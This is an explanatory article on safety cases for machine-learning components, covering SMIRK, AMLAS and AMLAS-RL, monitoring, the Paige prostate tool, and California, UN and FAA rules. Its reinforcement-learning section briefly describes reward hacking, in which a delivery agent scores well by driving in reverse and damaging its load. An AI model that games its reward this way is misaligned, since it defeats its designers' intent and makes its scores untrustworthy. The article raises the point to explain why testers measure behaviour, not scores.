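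However, the proof applies only to the images that the testers checked, not to new images that the network receives on the road. The limit on pixel changes may also mean little in practice, because an engineer who knows that a network tolerates a 6% change in every pixel still does not know whether it works in rain. Finally, the proofs need so much computation that they do not scale to many of the networks industry uses, as Paterson and colleagues reported in 2025. The SMIRK team relied on testing because it considered formal methods too immature for a network as complex as its own.

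Some properties are easier to connect to a hazard. *veriFIRE* (Amir, Freund and colleagues, 2022) describes attempts to verify an airborne wildfire detector that contains two deep neural networks. The researchers want to prove that if the system detects a fire, it will still detect the fire as it grows more intense. Losing a growing fire would clearly be dangerous. But the property does not cover fires that the system misses from the start, or false alarms, so the safety case would need other evidence for both.

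### How many tests support a claim

By the formula for failure-free trials, if a detector finds the sign in 59 independent samples without a miss, testers can claim at 95% confidence that it finds at least 95% of signs. To claim 99%, they need 299. Real detectors miss some signs, and each permitted miss makes the test longer:

| Misses allowed | Samples needed to claim 95% | Samples needed to claim 99% |
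|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The testers have to choose the sample size and the number of misses allowed before they begin. Suppose they plan for 59 samples with no misses, see one miss and then extend the test to 93 samples with one miss allowed. A detector that finds exactly 95% of signs would pass the original test about 5% of the time, but about 7.5% of the time if the testers could extend it. Retraining a model after a failure and testing it again on the same images is worse, because the images are no longer new to the developers.

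A detector also has to be much better than claimed to pass the test reliably. One that finds 99% of signs would still miss at least one of the 59 about 45% of the time.

These figures do not apply to consecutive video frames, because errors on the same sign tend to repeat. At 30 frames a second, 59 frames cover only two seconds and probably show a single sign. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of frames per sign and r is the correlation between errors on the same sign. If testers film 59 signs for 150 frames each, they have 8,850 frames, but these are equivalent to only about 117 independent samples at a correlation of 0.5, and 59 at a correlation of 1. The simplest remedy is to film many signs and pick one frame of each at random.

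The samples also have to represent the signs the car will meet, and deliberately difficult images do not. If a detector fails on 40 of 200 such images, it will not necessarily miss one sign in five on the road, because most signs are easier. Engineers cannot correct the failure rate by weighting the images, since the testers picked them for their difficulty and nobody knows how often similar ones occur. The detector could also pass all 200 but fail on a kind of sign nobody thought to include. And if testers find harder images every year, the pass rate may fall even as the detector improves.

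A team therefore needs a random sample from the planned routes as well as the difficult cases, and should report the two results separately. Engineers need the failure rate in service to calculate the risk from the whole car. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes how to break down a system's safety target into numerical requirements for its components. Engineers cannot show that a component meets such a requirement from its pass rate on difficult images.

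### SMIRK, a complete published case

SMIRK is an early example of a system whose safety case and supporting evidence are all public. Swedish companies and researchers built it in a two-year project and published the safety case, the code and 185 gigabytes of images. It runs only in a driving simulator, and the team warns against ever using it in a real vehicle.

The team kept the pedestrian braking system's operating domain as simple as possible: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLO network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the outlier check, rejects objects that do not resemble the training data. If the object also passes simple rules, such as that a pedestrian cannot be in mid-air, the car brakes as hard as it can.

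The simulator had eight pedestrian figures and five basic shapes, such as cones and cubes. The team divided these between the three data sets. The verification data showed a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker and two shapes. The results were:

| Measure | Requirement | Detector alone | With the outlier check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
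| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections, so the safety case depends on the outlier check. The check cut false detections by a factor of 14 but made misses near the car almost 18 times as common. Most of the remaining false detections were distant children with poorly drawn boxes, so braking for them would have been correct.

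The safety case concludes that the model meets every requirement, but its figures leave this in doubt. The written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, whereas the test report uses a limit of 3%. The full system had more than one miss in 2.3% of sequences, which is within the test report's limit but above the written one.

A more serious problem is that the average for missed pedestrians obscures how often the system missed the construction worker. When the team added the outlier check, the number of images in which the system missed him rose from 54 to 2,600, while the number for the woman rose only from 74 to 87. Nearly all the misses of the worker were within 50 metres, and the published counts imply a miss rate of more than 8% for him in that range, above the 7% limit. The outlier check had been trained on three figures in casual and business clothes,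 so it may have treated his clothing as an outlier. SMIRK ignores any object the check has rejected, so a single error can last for the whole encounter.

The 208,884 verification images also provide less evidence than one might expect from their number. They come from 1,888 simulated runs with three pedestrians and two shapes. The testers therefore had a sample of only three for checking whether the detector recognises kinds of people absent from its training data. Even if these three were chosen at random and the detector recognised them all, the result would support only the claim, at 95% confidence, that it recognises at least 37% of such people.

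The team then tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. There were 2,430 possible combinations of conditions, and the 25 scenarios covered every pair of conditions at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25, including the four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which hardly slowed before the impact. In the other, braking cut the car's speed from 11 to about 3 m/s. SMIRK recognised the pedestrian immediately in both cases, so a better detector would not have prevented either collision. SMIRK never braked in the 13 scenarios with basic shapes.

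Those shapes are a poor substitute for everything a real car might mistake for a person. A simulated scene contains only what somebody programs into it, and the team reports that this particularly limits the examples of non-pedestrian objects. The SMIRK case is therefore good evidence that an outside team can follow AMLAS from start to finish, but weak evidence about pedestrian detection on real roads.

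### A wildfire alert from orbit

York researchers Hawkins, Picardi and Donnell (2023) also published a full AMLAS case, *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, for a model that runs on a satellite and detects wildfires. Such a system can respond sooner with several small satellites over a region. The satellite sends its alert to emergency services on the ground, according to the University of York's *Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*.

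The safety argument centres on two hazards, a missed fire and a false alert, and traces how each is controlled through the AMLAS stages. The developers face the same trade-off as for stop signs, but the consequences are different. A missed fire can spread until somebody else reports it, while a false alert may send crews away from where they are needed.

### When the model learns from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the method behind the AI Clinician, software called an agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. It learns this policy from the rewards and penalties for its actions. The situations it encounters depend on its earlier actions, so developers cannot collect all its training data in advance.

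*Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) presents a safety case for a learned component of a small self-driving car, but applies only stages 1, 2 and 6 of AMLAS. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts all six stages in a method called AMLAS-RL.

The largest change is in stage 3, where three plans replace the three data sets. The training plan describes the simulator and how each practice run starts and ends. The developers also write an internal test plan, and independent testers write a verification plan that the developers are not allowed to see. The four data properties now apply mainly to the simulator, which must, for example, reproduce the physics accurately and cover the whole operating domain.

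In stage 4, the development log has to include the reward function, the formula that turns the agent's behaviour into a score. An agent may score well by behaving in a way nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse and damage its load. A high score is therefore not evidence of safety, and testers have to measure what the agent does.

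Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. The developers rewarded the vehicle for getting closer to the goal, and penalised it slightly for being in an unsafe zone and heavily for a collision. They then ran 1,000 trials. The verification team ran 500 trials from random positions and another 250 with the vehicle starting close to the obstacle.

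| Measure | Requirement | Developers' trials | Random verification trials | Trials near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps in any mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The verification team also used the results of 5,000 runs to build a simplified probability model of the vehicle, and calculated a success rate of 60.4% from it. The calculation is exact for the simplified model, but the model's probabilities are estimates from those runs.

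Imrie and colleagues are generous in accepting that the random trials met the requirements. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. To show at 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 60%, the vehicle would have needed about 626 successes instead of 602. The average time in unsafe zones is also the wrong measure, because the requirement limits every mission to 20 steps in those zones, and an average of 15.5 could include many missions that far exceeded that limit.

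The published formulas contain two apparent misprints, which show why assessors should check formulas. The reward function subtracts penalties that are already negative, so as printed it would reward the vehicle for hitting the obstacle. The formal properties use the code for a collision where they should use the code for reaching the goal. The low collision rate suggests that the software itself was correct. In a real project, though, the first mistake could train a vehicle to crash, and the second could lead a team to prove the wrong property.

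The vehicle failed the requirements on reaching the goal and on unsafe zones when it was near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3 to reconsider all three plans. The training plan had placed every object at random, which probably gave the vehicle few starts close to the obstacle, and a revised plan could include more such starts.

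## Deployment, monitoring and changes to the system

Stage 6 of AMLAS covers installing the model in the car and using it in service. Testers check the model on their own computers with stored images, but in the car it runs on a smaller computer and gets its images from a moving camera, on roads that change over the years.

### Testing the compressed model in the car

The stage has four activities, which engineers repeat for every later update:

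1. They log each assumption about the target system that could make the model unsafe if it proved wrong. The log covers the computer, the sensors, the software libraries and the inputs the model is likely to meet.
2. They compare the real hardware and software with the log. Any difference, such as a newer version of a library, needs evidence that it does no harm.
3. They install the component and test it in place, following a plan that gives the expected results and explains why these tests are enough.
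4. They fill in the argument pattern. Besides the platform and the tests, it has to cover how the manufacturer will respond if an assumption stops being true in service.

In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues suppose that the car's computer matches the one in the log but needs a lighter software library than the developers used. Converting the model for this library makes its weights less precise. For example, cutting each weight from 32 bits to 8 would shrink a network with seven million weights from 28 megabytes to 7, but each weight could then take only 256 values. If the weights ran from −1 to 1, rounding would shift each by up to 0.004. Nobody can tell from the size of these shifts which images the model will now get wrong, so the team reruns the verification tests on the car's own hardware.

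Even a small loss of accuracy from compression can make a model fail a test that the original passed. Suppose the original model found all 6,000 signs in a test and the compressed one misses three. Its miss rate in the test is one in 2,000, exactly the invented limit from earlier, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as one in 770, so it fails. The developers can then try other compression settings on the internal test data.

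The tests also have to measure how fast the car's computer processes images. If it can process only 10 frames a second instead of 30, the time from the first to the third of three consecutive detections grows from about 0.07 seconds to 0.2. At 16 m/s, the car travels two metres further before it starts to brake, and it had no distance to spare. Engineers would miss this if they fed in stored images one at a time and measured only accuracy.

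### Monitoring the component and the requirements

Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the running component against its safety requirements, so that the system can switch to another component or a safer mode if the component does not meet them. Offline monitoring looks for changes in the environment or the organisation that could make the requirements out of date.

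Online monitoring is difficult because a detector cannot report the stop signs it misses, so the car needs another source of information. A surveyed map can reveal a sign that the detector did not report, but staff then have to check whether a van was hiding the sign or somebody had removed it. Late detections are easier to count. If the detector first reports a sign at 30 metres, the car can calculate that it should have detected the sign 50 metres earlier.

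A detector can meet every requirement while the requirements go out of date. A town might put up a new kind of temporary stop sign, or a hospital might change its rules for admitting patients to intensive care. No sensor reports such changes, so somebody has to look for them at set intervals. California makes part of this a legal duty. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, requires manufacturers to certify that they will provide any necessary software updates at least once a year, and by the date any relevant change in traffic law takes effect. They must also keep their maps up to date. If a customer owns or leases the car, the manufacturer must not let it drive itself on public roads until it has the available updates.

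### An incomplete tissue map in prostate diagnosis

The prostate-cancer tool mentioned earlier is the Paige Prostate Suite, which analyses digitised biopsy slides. It labels each slide as benign or suspicious. On a suspicious slide, it marks the most suspicious spot and adds a tissue map that obscures the areas classified as harmless. It also grades the cancer and uses the map to calculate the tumour's length.

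Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025), in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, studied how one British hospital trust used the tool. They drew the path of a biopsy from the patient to the final diagnosis and considered what would happen if information at each step was missing, unwanted, early, late or incorrect. They identified eight hazards. In one, the tool correctly flags a slide as suspicious but its map covers only part of the tumour.

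The original study supports a more modest account than that of Paterson and colleagues, who describe this as a hazard that nobody had identified at the design stage. Paige's hazard log already had a general entry for wrong measurement or grading of cancer. The incomplete map was a more precise version of that entry, which the study's team found by analysing the hospital's workflow. The team does not report a patient whose map was incomplete. The map was also a later addition, which the version approved in the United States did not have.

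The finding reopened the hazard analysis that feeds stage 1, but earlier work does not seem to have been revisited. Jia and colleagues rated the hazard as unlikely and minor. The measures against it were Paige's own tests, training that warns pathologists about such maps, and the instruction that pathologists make the final decision. The model did not change, because Paige locks it in each release and hospitals cannot adjust it.

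A more serious rating could have required new work at every stage. Engineers would have needed a stage 2 requirement for the share of a tumour that the map must cover and, to test it, slides on which experts had outlined the tumours. Paige had trained its detection model only on the diagnosis for each slide to avoid such detailed marking, so stage 3 would have been expensive. Retraining and verification would have followed.

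The map also protects against another hazard, in which the tool flags the right slide but marks a harmless spot on it. In an earlier study without the map, a misplaced spot led one pathologist to change a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign. Jia and colleagues now rate this hazard's severity as negligible, partly because the map shows the other suspicious areas. In one case, the marked spot was harmless but the map included the tumour, just 0.6 mm long. However, the same model produces the spot and the map, so both could be wrong on the same slide. The negligible rating therefore depends on incomplete maps being rare, and the safety case should link the two hazards.

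Other hazards came from the hospital's own computers. The trust removed patients' identities before sending slides to Paige, which created a risk of attaching results to the wrong patient. Its IT staff added a unique link for each patient to prevent this. The other two trusts in the project connected the tool differently, so a manufacturer could hardly have foreseen every such problem.

Jia and colleagues based their ratings on judgement because they had too little operating data to calculate how often each hazard occurred. The evidence needed to support their safety argument was also not yet available. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* later provided more data, covering 1,613 cases at three sites, 1,049 of them with AI. The hospitals first worked without the tool to establish a baseline. Once the tool was introduced, pathologists completed and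 locked their own reports before looking at the AI's results. The study team recorded and resolved disagreements before anyone issued the diagnosis.

When doctors decide before seeing the AI's answer, monitoring can reveal the errors of both the doctor and the tool. If they see the answer first, nobody can tell what they would have decided alone. The number of cases is still small for assessing rare harms. By the 3/p rule, even 1,049 cases without a harmful error would show only that such errors occur in fewer than 0.3% of cases.

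### Connecting measurements to claims

In a dynamic safety case, engineers attach measured indicators to the claims that depend on them and set a limit for each indicator. When a measurement crosses its limit, someone must review the claim. Paterson and colleagues cite a framework by Denney and Pai, who applied the idea to uncrewed aircraft that use neural networks to taxi. Denney and Pai derived indicators for the aircraft and defined how it should recover when an indicator shows a problem. Lee and colleagues also want to link safety claims to live measurements.

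For the stop-sign detector, the links might look like this. The limits are invented.

| Indicator | Claim it bears on | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to process a frame | The computer keeps up with the camera | 33 milliseconds | The car slows down at once and stops somewhere safe if the delay continues |
| Signs on the map that the detector missed | The car misses at most one sign in 2,000 | 11 in a week across the fleet | Engineers review the recordings and can restrict the service |
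| Signs first detected closer than 80 metres at top speed | The car has room to stop | 1% in a week | Engineers look for a common cause, such as dirty lenses |
| Share of signs in fog | The operating domain description is correct | 2% in a month | Engineers recalculate the risk for the route |

The first response has to be automatic because there is no time for people to discuss the problem. The others require judgement because the cause may be the detector, the map or the weather.

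An alert limit has to balance false alarms against slow detection. Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 miles a week, passes 20,000 stop signs and normally misses five of them. If the limit is 11 misses a week, chance alone would trigger an alert about once every 73 weeks, which is tolerable. If the miss rate rose to one in 1,000, the fleet would miss about 20 signs a week and reach the limit in the first week with 99% probability. At one in 2,000, the most the safety case allows, it would reach the limit in only 42% of weeks. Engineers should therefore also track the total over several weeks, which reveals a gradual decline in performance sooner.

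A rise in missed signs is harder for a small operator to detect. If its fleet passes 1,000 signs a week, it would normally miss one every four weeks, so the operator might take months to notice that the rate had doubled. The operator is better off watching late detections, which happen more often and may give an earlier warning.

### Working through one update

Suppose the manufacturer retrains the detector to recognise faded signs. In the same release, it raises the car's top speed from 16 to 20 m/s, or from 58 to 72 km/h. The engineers go through the claims in the safety case and mark each one:

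| Claim | Effect of the update | Reason and next step |
|---|---|---|
| The camera is 1.3 metres above the road and has a 60-degree lens | Stands | The update changes only software |
| The boxes on the original training images are accurate | Stands | Those images are the same, but the team has to check the labels on the new ones |
| The detector finds signs in 95% of frames | Needs new evidence | Testers rerun verification on the compressed new model |
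| False detections stay below 1% of frames | Needs new evidence | A detector that accepts faded signs may also accept other pale shapes |
| Fog below a proven level does not change the result | Needs new evidence | The proof applies only to the old weights |
| Detecting a sign at 80 metres leaves room to stop | Falls | At 20 m/s, the car needs 120 metres with gentle braking |
| The fleet's record shows at most one missed sign in 2,000 | Falls | The record belongs to the old detector |

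The speed increase causes more work, although it looks like the smaller change. If the manufacturer wants to keep the gentle braking, the engineers have to go back to stage 2 and raise the detection distance to 120 metres. At that distance, the sign is only about 10 pixels wide in the image, down from 16, so they also need new images in stage 3. It would be sensible to split the release, so that drivers can have the better detector at the old speed while the team works on the speed increase.

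The average score can also hide new failures. Suppose the old detector missed ten signs out of 20,000. The new one finds eight of those ten but misses six that the old one found, so it misses eight in total. This is an improvement overall, but six junctions have become more dangerous. The team should look at each of those six signs to see whether they have something in common.

Before the new detector controls any car, the manufacturer can run it alongside the old one on the same camera images and compare the results. The fleet in the example would pass 6,000 signs in about two days. The comparison gives the team realistic evidence about missed signs, but does not show how other drivers would react to the new detector's unnecessary stops. The manufacturer could learn that by releasing the update to a few cars first.

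### When a supplier changes the model

The change analysis works only if the owner knows about the change. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on a model from another company, which may update it without notice. The safety case then describes an old version of the system. This would happen in the government tender process discussed earlier if the supplier changed the model behind the AI reviewer without notice.

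Paige's arrangement is safer in this respect because every hospital in the project has the same fixed version, and current rules require a new review of an updated algorithm. A buyer without such protection can ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes in the contract, and can record which version produced each output, though these measures depend on the supplier keeping its word.

The owner can also rerun a fixed set of test cases every day and compare the answers. If the cases are typical and independent, a set of 200 has an 87% chance of revealing a new error that affects 1% of inputs, but only an 18% chance of revealing one that affects one input in 1,000. The daily test is therefore good at detecting that the model has changed, but provides only weak evidence that the changed model is safe. If the answers shift, the owner has to repeat the full evaluation and should have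 another way to do the task in the meantime, such as the second human reviewer. Developers of general-purpose models address how they handle updates in their own safety cases.

### What California requires of driverless vehicles

Companies that run driverless vehicles often change their software, routes and operating conditions, so they have to carry evidence over from one version or place to the next. California adopted new rules for these companies on 28 April 2026, some of which take effect in stages. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to offer a commercial service. Each test phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Robotaxi companies must also meet separate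 requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The mileage is enough to support some claims but far too little for others. At 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles, a car passes 10,000 signs in 50,000 miles, more than the 6,000 needed to support the limit in the example. But 50,000 miles without a serious crash would support only the claim that such crashes happen less than once in about 17,000 miles, a distance many people drive in two years. The rest of the argument has to come from the safety case.

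California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a safety case in much the same way as engineers do. Its conclusion has to be that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must cover five areas:

- functional safety, which concerns faults in the hardware and software
- safety of the intended function, which concerns harm from a system that has no fault but cannot cope with a situation
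- AI safety
- cybersecurity
- operational safety

It also has to describe the vehicle's use and operating domain, the tests, fleet maintenance, the work of remote assistants and incident response. The section on remote assistance has to include the average and longest delays in communication with the vehicle.

The California DMV removed the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case because manufacturers must refine the case throughout the system's life, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. It also decided to accept a description of the evidence instead of all the evidence, which could be highly technical and very long. This is practical, but a description can leave out the weak points. In the SMIRK case, readers could find the high miss rate for the construction worker only because the team had published the detailed counts. The department can request more information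 and consult outside experts, and the value of its review will depend on how often it does so.

### Which changes need approval

A manufacturer with a Californian permit has to apply again before it makes any of seven changes:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph above the one on the permit
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restriction, such as a ban on driving in fog
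- a new vehicle make or model
- different days or hours of operation

The application must include an updated safety case. It also requires another 25,000 miles of testing for an ordinary car, or 250,000 for a heavy truck.

A software update alone is not on the list, so the manufacturer in the example could retrain its detector without prior approval. It could also raise the top speed by 4 m/s (about 9 mph), although the car would then need 50% more distance to stop. Starting the service an hour earlier in the morning, however, would need approval. Leaving software off the list prevents a long review from delaying an urgent safety fix, but it also means the public depends on the manufacturer's own change analysis for some of the most important changes.

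After release, the department can also limit the fleet's size, area or hours, or require a driver in the vehicle, until the manufacturer shows that it has dealt with the problem. It can suspend a permit at once if the vehicles pose an imminent hazard.

The department needs useful indicators to decide when to act. It used to collect reports of disengagements, in which the vehicle leaves autonomous mode, but concluded that they revealed little about safety because they included routine and precautionary interventions. Manufacturers now report system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking and collisions. These reports might not include a missed stop sign if nothing malfunctioned and nobody was hurt, but the police can now issue a notice to the manufacturer when its vehicle breaks a traffic law.

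### Carrying evidence to a new place

California lets manufacturers of heavy trucks count miles driven outside the state for up to 400,000 of the 500,000 test miles required under a testing permit, if they also supply the reports that California would have required. The summary of that testing must cover an operating domain that is the same as the intended one or comparable to it. "Comparable" is as open to dispute here as "similar" is in the European rail regulation.

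The rules contain no such allowance for ordinary cars. When a robotaxi company expands to another city in California, it must test throughout the intended operating domain, but the rules do not set a minimum number of miles there. The company therefore has to decide which of its claims depend on the city.

Suppose a company moves its self-driving cars from a flat city to a hilly one without changing the cars or their software. The computer still processes frames at the same speed, and the sensor tests are still valid. But on a 10% downhill slope, gravity cancels almost half of the gentle braking assumed earlier, so the stopping distance from 16 m/s grows from 80 metres to about 141. The claim that the car has room to stop no longer holds, even though the detector works as before. The car would have to brake harder or drive more slowly on such streets. The company should test this on the steepest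 ones, because even thousands more miles on flat roads would not show whether the car can stop in time on a hill.

### The UN rules and the United Kingdom

The United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations adopted international rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation for approving vehicles and a Global Technical Regulation. The UN Regulation appears as number 185 in the amended draft on GlobalAutoRegs. Each participating country puts the Global Technical Regulation into effect through its own rule-making, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

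Manufacturers need an audited safety management system for the vehicle's full life cycle, and their virtual test tools must meet strict credibility standards, as UN News (2026) reports. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the technical regulation's other main duties: testing in simulation, on tracks and on real roads; writing a safety case to show that the system can safely perform the whole driving task; and monitoring and reporting on the vehicles after release.

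Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to prepare the way for driverless vehicles in the United Kingdom by providing a uniform approach to safety, approval and data recording.

Sidley describes the draft technical regulation as based on safety assurance instead of stated performance figures. A manufacturer is therefore unlikely to find a permitted number of missed stop signs in it, and has to choose and defend its own limit. The January draft did set a general standard, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* gives as at least the level of a competent and careful human driver. This is stricter than requiring cars to crash less often than average, because ordinary crash statistics include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

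## Stage reviews by regulators and independent assessors

A manufacturer that sets its own limit for missed stop signs needs somebody outside the team to judge whether the limit is strict enough. Stage reviews bring in this assessor at set points during the project, when changes are easier to make. Correcting a gap in the training images after the car is finished would take months of work.

### What a stage review needs

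A useful review has six elements:

- Entry conditions set out what the team must finish first. Without them, the team can answer any criticism by saying that it has not reached that part yet.
- A fixed version of the evidence ensures that the team and the reviewer are discussing the same thing. For a learned model, this includes the images, labels, training code, settings and weights. The team can record a hash of each file, which is a short code that changes if anybody alters the file.
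- An independent reviewer did none of the work and loses nothing by criticising it.
- The questions follow the claims in the safety case. For the stop-sign detector, one would be how the engineers know that 95% of frames is enough.
- Recorded findings state what the reviewer examined, what was wrong and who has to correct it.
- The reviewer, or somebody who acts on the reviewer's advice, has the power to stop the project or send it back.

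Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, had signed off BAE Systems' work without reading the company's reports. An outside reviewer therefore also needs enough time to examine the evidence and a record of which parts they read.

### The four reviews of aircraft software

Aviation has an unusually detailed published scheme. The software standard DO-178B, from 1992, sets objectives for how a company plans, writes and tests software for aircraft. The objectives are strictest for level A, where a failure could cause a crash, and much lighter for level D, where the effects would be minor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told its staff how to check these objectives in Order 8110.49, which dates from 2003. An amended version, the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011), describes four reviews, known as stages of involvement:

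| Review | When | What must be ready | What reviewers examine | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning | The company has finished its first set of plans | Plans and standards that the company has checked, approved and placed under version control | Whether following the plans would meet every objective, and whether the software has the right level | The company revises its plans |
| 2. Development | At least half of the requirements, design and code is complete | Requirements, design and code that the company has reviewed and linked to one another | Samples of those links, with problem reports and quality records | Corrections, or documented changes to the plans that both sides accept |
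| 3. Verification | At least half of the test evidence is complete | Reviewed development data, test cases that the company has run, and a controlled test environment | Samples of tests and results, and how much of the requirements and code the tests cover | More tests, or corrections to the software |
| 4. Final | The company has built and tested the final version | All the records, including a summary of the work and a list of exact versions | Remaining problem reports and compliance with all the objectives | Approval, or corrections first |

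The second review takes place when half of the code is written. That is enough to show how the developers work, and they can still change their habits before they write the rest. The FAA did not require four separate visits. Some projects could combine reviews, others needed more, and staff could examine documents remotely.

The leader of the review team contacted the company at least six weeks before a visit and sent written notice at least four weeks before. The company sent its plans to every reviewer at least ten working days before the visit. The team needed somebody who understood software engineering and somebody who knew the system's safety assessment. Its report was due within six weeks of the visit, so a review could take three months from first contact to written result.

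Reviewers sorted their comments into findings and observations. A finding is a failure to show that the software meets an objective, such as an untested requirement. An observation is a suggestion for improving the process, which the company can ignore and still obtain approval. The report had to explain how the reviewers reached each finding in enough detail for someone to reconstruct the reasoning years later.

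The reviewers' power came mainly from the FAA's final approval. A company could keep writing code after a bad second review, but it had to deal with the findings before the FAA would approve the software. That gives a company a good reason to correct mistakes early, though one short of money or time may gamble that the FAA will accept a weaker argument later.

### Sampling and full review

The FAA calls sampling the primary means of assessing compliance. A reviewer might pick one requirement for the aircraft system and follow it through the software requirements, design and code to a test and its result.

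Suppose that the software has 1,000 requirements and the reviewer checks 50 of them, chosen at random. If the company forgot to test 50 of the 1,000, the reviewer has a 93% chance of finding at least one gap. If it forgot ten, the chance is 40%, and if it forgot only one, the chance is 5%. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect repeated mistakes, but it can easily miss an isolated one such as the Ariane 5 fault.

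Full review finds more than sampling but takes far longer, and a reviewer who has to read everything may read it badly. It is probably best to check every item relevant to the most severe hazards and a random sample of the rest. For the stop-sign detector, the reviewer could look at every image of a damaged sign in fog, then at a few hundred random images from the rest of the set. The reviewer should choose the sample after the team has finalised the evidence, so that nobody can improve the chosen items beforehand. Reviewers also need separate results for each group, as the SMIRK case showed.

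### How closely the regulator looks

The FAA also delegated reviews to designated engineering representatives. These are engineers whom the FAA authorises to check compliance on its behalf, although they work directly with or for the software developer. To decide how much to do itself, the FAA scored a project on 25 criteria. The highest possible total was 212 points:

- 115 for the company's experience, ability and record
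- 55 for the designated engineers
- 42 for the system, with more points for simple and familiar designs

A higher score meant less involvement by the FAA. For level A software, a score above 130 reduced that involvement from high to medium. A company with full marks for itself and its designated engineers would have 170 points, even if its system was so complex and new that the system itself scored zero. Past success is some evidence of competence, but the Nimrod shows the danger of giving it so much weight. As a safeguard, the FAA's involvement in level A and B projects was normally high, whatever the score, if new technology raised questions that FAA policy did not answer. A neural network in a flight-critical system would almost certainly have raised such questions.

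### What has replaced the order

The FAA has since withdrawn these instructions. In April 2017, its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) deleted part of the chapter on reviews to allow more flexibility, and the whole chapter on scoring to fit the agency's newer rules on risk. *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), Order 8110.49A, replaced the entire document on 29 March 2018 and covers both DO-178B and its successor, DO-178C. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec lists the new order as current, at 19 pages compared with more than 90 for the old one. Engineers still commonly organise their work around the four reviews.

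In Europe, EASA's *Software Aspects of Certification* (2011), a draft memorandum presented as non-binding, contained the same four reviews. EASA's *Software Aspects of Certification* (2013) adapted the memorandum to DO-178C. The agency's accepted method for showing compliance is now in EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, which is as close as practicable to the FAA's equivalent. Under AMC 20-115D, review findings can affect later projects, because a company may keep using its old DO-178B process for new software only if the process has no known deficiencies, including any that an audit or review has revealed.

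### The W-shaped process

The second of the four reviews depends on links between requirements and code. A reviewer cannot trace a requirement such as "detect the stop sign" to particular weights in a neural network, so aviation regulators needed another way to organise the evidence.

Aircraft engineers usually picture a project as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to detailed design, then up the right side from tests of small parts to tests of the whole system. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean added a second V for machine learning in a joint report in 2020. As *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains, the second V continues traditional verification once developers start to implement the model. A diagram from EASA (2021) gives these steps:

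1. Engineers decide which system requirements apply to the learned component.
2. The team collects and prepares the data.
3. Developers plan the learning process.
4. They train the model.
5. They verify the trained model, which completes the first V.
6. Engineers turn the model into software for the aircraft's computer.
7. They verify this version, called the inference model, and integrate it.
8. Independent checkers verify the data and the learning process.
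9. Engineers verify that the component meets its requirements.

Most of these steps have a counterpart in AMLAS. The W adds a second, independent check of the data and training after the model is running on its target computer. This could catch an error the developers missed, but it comes late. A fault in the data would send the team back from step 8 to step 2, so an outside reviewer should look at the images earlier.

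All this serves what EASA calls learning assurance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the work needed to be sufficiently confident that the team has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The paper also warns that car engineers and EASA use "operational design domain" differently. Car engineers use it for the conditions in which the whole vehicle works. EASA calls those conditions the "operational domain" and uses "operational design domain" only for those of the learned component.

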